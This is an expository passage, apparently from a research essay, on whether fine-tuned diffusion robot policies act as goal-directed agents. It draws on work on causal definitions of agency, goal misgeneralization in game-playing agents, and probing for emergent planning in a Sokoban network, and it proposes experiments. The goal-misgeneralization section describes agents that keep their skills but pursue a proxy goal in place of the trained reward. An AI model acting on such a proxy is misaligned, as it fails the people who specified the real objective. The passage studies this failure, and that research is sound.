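In one example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares, and the cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Going right therefore finds the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1), and going left finds it 30% of the time. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse moves as it chose with probability only 0.25, the two percentages swap, and a mouse that has had a chance to learn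 about the new ice will go left. By running such experiments on each part of a system, an observer can work out which variables are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve.

Under the definition, Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement-learning training process as an agent, because training in a different world would produce a different policy. The finished policy generally isn't an agent, because its weights are frozen. Similarly, they count the process of designing a thermostat as an agent, but not the thermostat itself. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would work as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known.

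The equivalent for a fine-tuned policy is a robot with a reversed motor. N(2,1) still produces actions around 2, but these now take the robot to around −2. The policy can react to what it sees, so it may correct for a bump or a misplaced part, but with reversed controls each correction would push it further off. By this definition, the simple claim is almost backwards, because the agent exists during fine-tuning and the frozen policy is what that agent produced.

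In actor-critic training, Kenton and colleagues model the policy (the actor) as trying to satisfy the critic, and the critic as trying to match the real reward. Only the critic adapts directly to how the world works, and the actor adapts to the critic. An analysis that doesn't treat the actor as a decision-maker wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world. The developer of a Diffusion-QL policy removes the critic, which was the part that tracked consequences, before deployment.

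Some policies could be exceptions. If a policy is given recent observations and trained with motors that sometimes reverse, it could learn to detect a reversal and compensate. It would then adapt without any change to its weights. Few diffusion policies receive enough history for this, but larger robot models might.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition requires someone to label certain variables, such as how slippery the ice is, as mechanisms, and that the same mouse counts as an agent only with those labels. Kenton and colleagues accept the related point that whether a variable counts as a decision depends on which other variables the model includes.

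### Goals that generalize wrongly

Some failures provide evidence that a frozen network can carry something like a goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO to play simple video games, then changed the games. In CoinRun, the agent runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

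They call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills but appears to optimize something other than the training reward. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the new behavior, that the system is pursuing some reward or that it is a device following fixed rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the first explanation predicts the behavior better and the true reward is low.

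The other experiments show how arbitrary the learned goal can be. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another agent had to collect keys to open chests, but earned points only for the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless and collecting them delayed its reward.

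The keys experiment comes close to a devaluation test, and the agent behaved as if by habit. The CoinRun agent is harder to classify. "Get to the far right" predicts its behavior on levels it has never seen, so it is doing more than repeating a fixed sequence of button presses. But the rule is simple enough that we need not assume the network represents the far right and plans how to get there. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives, such as heading for a tall wall, could also fit the behavior.

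Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the learned goal. The later paper *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. In the first maze experiment, however, where the goal was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, agents kept relying on location until the cheese was placed across quite a large region.

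Keeping the objective separate prevents this only if the separate objective is correct. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic had also learned a location shortcut, though a different one from the policy's. If a developer saved that critic for guidance, it would steer the policy toward one part of the screen. The original reward, 10 points for touching the coin, doesn't have this flaw.

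Robot demonstrations can lead to the same kind of shortcut. If the bin is always on the right, the goals "put the can in the bin" and "put the can on the right" earn identical rewards, so fine-tuning can't distinguish between them.

### Planning inside a network nobody taught to plan

Researchers can't tell from behavior alone whether a network searches internally, so they have to look inside the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first evidence of this kind that an agent without an explicit model of its world can learn to plan. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle on an 8×8 grid in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network that performs three rounds of internal computation before each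 move and was trained on 250 million moves.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by those evaluations when it acts. They tested for planning in stages.

They first tested whether the network stores its future moves. For each square of the board, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal state whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Another probe did the same for the player's steps. The smallest probes had 160 parameters, too few to work out a solution, and were trained on 3,000 games. They far outperformed probes given only the board, so the information had to come from the network's computation.

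The probes also made the plans visible as arrows on the board. The arrows tended to form connected paths, extending forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. When an obvious route turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues could steer the agent by altering these internal representations. This intervention makes the evidence convincing, because a probe alone could pick up information that the network stores but never uses.

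Model-free training can therefore produce a network that searches, so such a policy need not be a collection of habits. It is less clear how far this carries over to diffusion policies. Sokoban players who don't think ahead do badly, but that may not be true of many manipulation tasks. The Sokoban network also has more memory. It carries 6,144 numbers of internal state from one round of computation to the next, whereas a denoising chain passes along only the partly finished action, which is 35 numbers for a chunk of five actions with seven coordinates each. The diffusion network can recompute a plan from the camera image at every step, but it has little room to store one between steps.

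Diffuser already outputs a plan, a sequence of future states and actions, and acts on it. Without guidance, it doesn't evaluate whether the plan is good; the return network does that. Fine-tuning would remove this separate step, so by Bush and colleagues' criteria the guided system more clearly counts as planning than a fine-tuned one, unless someone finds the evaluation inside the fine-tuned network.

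### Testing a diffusion policy

None of these experiments used a diffusion policy. MacDermott and colleagues worked with a gridworld, Langosco and colleagues with feedforward networks playing games, and Bush and colleagues with a recurrent network. It is unclear whether anyone has run comparable tests on a diffusion policy before and after fine-tuning.

A good first test for a goal would use the Avoid task, in which a policy fine-tuned with DPPO learned to take the topmost route past a set of obstacles. Shifting the whole layout on the table would show whether the policy learned to take the topmost route or to pass through particular coordinates. Reversing one motor would test whether it can adapt, and giving it a longer memory would make that test fairer. To look for planning, a researcher could train probes to predict the route from the network's internal activations at the start of denoising,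 when the noisy action contains almost no information about the route. If the probes succeed, changing those activations should make the arm take a different route. The base policy needs the same tests, because fine-tuning can't have caused anything the base policy already does.
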